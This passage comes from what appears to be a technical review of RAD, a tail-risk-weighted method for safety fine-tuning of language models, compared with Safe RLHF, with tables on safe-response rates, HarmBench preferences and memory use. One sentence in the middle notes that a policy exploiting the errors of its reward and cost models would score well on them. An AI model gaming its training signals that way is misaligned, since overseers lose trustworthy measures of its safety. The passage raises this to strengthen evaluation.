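Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters, using three seeds per method. They required an improvement of κ = 10 and gave Safe RLHF a matching limit of −10 on average cost. The table gives the share of responses that the trained cost model classed as safe, and helpfulness relative to Safe RLHF as scored by the trained reward model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two responses, one from RAD and one from Safe RLHF. The last column shows how often it chose each, and the rest were ties. The power, exponential and Wang weights all rise smoothly towards the most harmful responses.

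| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | HarmBench: RAD / Safe RLHF preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | similar | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% ± 0 | lower | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% ± 0 | similar | 24.7% / 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% ± 1 | similar | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% ± 1 | similar | 28.0% / 19.9% |

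Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD's responses as consistently safer, but two versions did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. One used equal weights, and the other weighted only costs near the 90th percentile and gave safe responses 88% of the time. The versions that emphasised the whole tail did better. As expected for a tail objective, the CVaR version had a lower cost than Safe RLHF in the worst tenth, though its average cost was higher.

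The first two measures come from the same reward and cost models that guided training, so an actor that had learned to exploit their errors would score well. HarmBench is a better test because its judge is independent. The power version had the clearest advantage there, with a standard deviation of less than 3 percentage points on each figure. The CVaR version's lead was well within the variation between seeds. GPT-4o-mini's choices still cannot replace human judgements of rare, severe harm.

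The methods also used different optimisers. Safe RLHF used PPO, while RAD used a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. The equal-weights version of RAD is a partial control because it used REINFORCE without emphasising the tail. It was no safer than Safe RLHF, which suggests that the tail weights account for at least some of RAD's improvement. A more direct test would train a model using REINFORCE with Safe RLHF's limit on average cost.

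### Where the memory saving comes from

Chittepu and colleagues trained RAD on two A100 graphics processors but needed four for Safe RLHF. They attribute the difference to the memory needed to store and train Safe RLHF's critic. RAD uses REINFORCE, which has no critic. It samples two responses to each prompt and uses each one's score as the baseline for the other. If the scores are 3 and 1, the first response has an advantage of 2 and the second an advantage of −2, so no critic is needed to predict the expected score.

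The same approach works with a limit on average cost, where each response's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. The saving therefore comes from the optimiser and doesn't require a risk measure. The table gives rough memory needs on the same assumptions as before, with all of a method's networks the same size. It leaves out the memory for processing text, which can be substantial.

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
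|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF with PPO | 3 | 3 | 162 GB | 378 GB |
| Average-cost limit with REINFORCE | 1 | 3 | 66 GB | 154 GB |
| RAD with REINFORCE | 1 | 3 | 66 GB | 154 GB |
| SafeDPO | 1 | 1 | 54 GB | 126 GB |

Removing the two critics saves far more memory than removing the reward and cost models, because the critics are being trained and the other two models are frozen. SafeDPO saves only modestly more memory, but it also avoids training the reward and cost models beforehand and generating new responses during training.

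### FSPO and the risk of unstable training

*FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also trains a language model without a critic, but uses "risk" to mean the risk that training becomes unstable. Its controller adjusts settings such as the number of sampled responses and the strength of the drift penalty during training. The paper measures accuracy in repairing structured text, so its results provide no evidence about harmful responses.

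The experiments are more relevant to how much compute tuning takes. FSPO took 10.56 GPU-hours per seed, including fitting the controller, compared with 40.73 for PB2, which searches for good settings by training several models at once. FSPO was also slightly more accurate on held-out prompts, at 66.11% compared with 64.47%.
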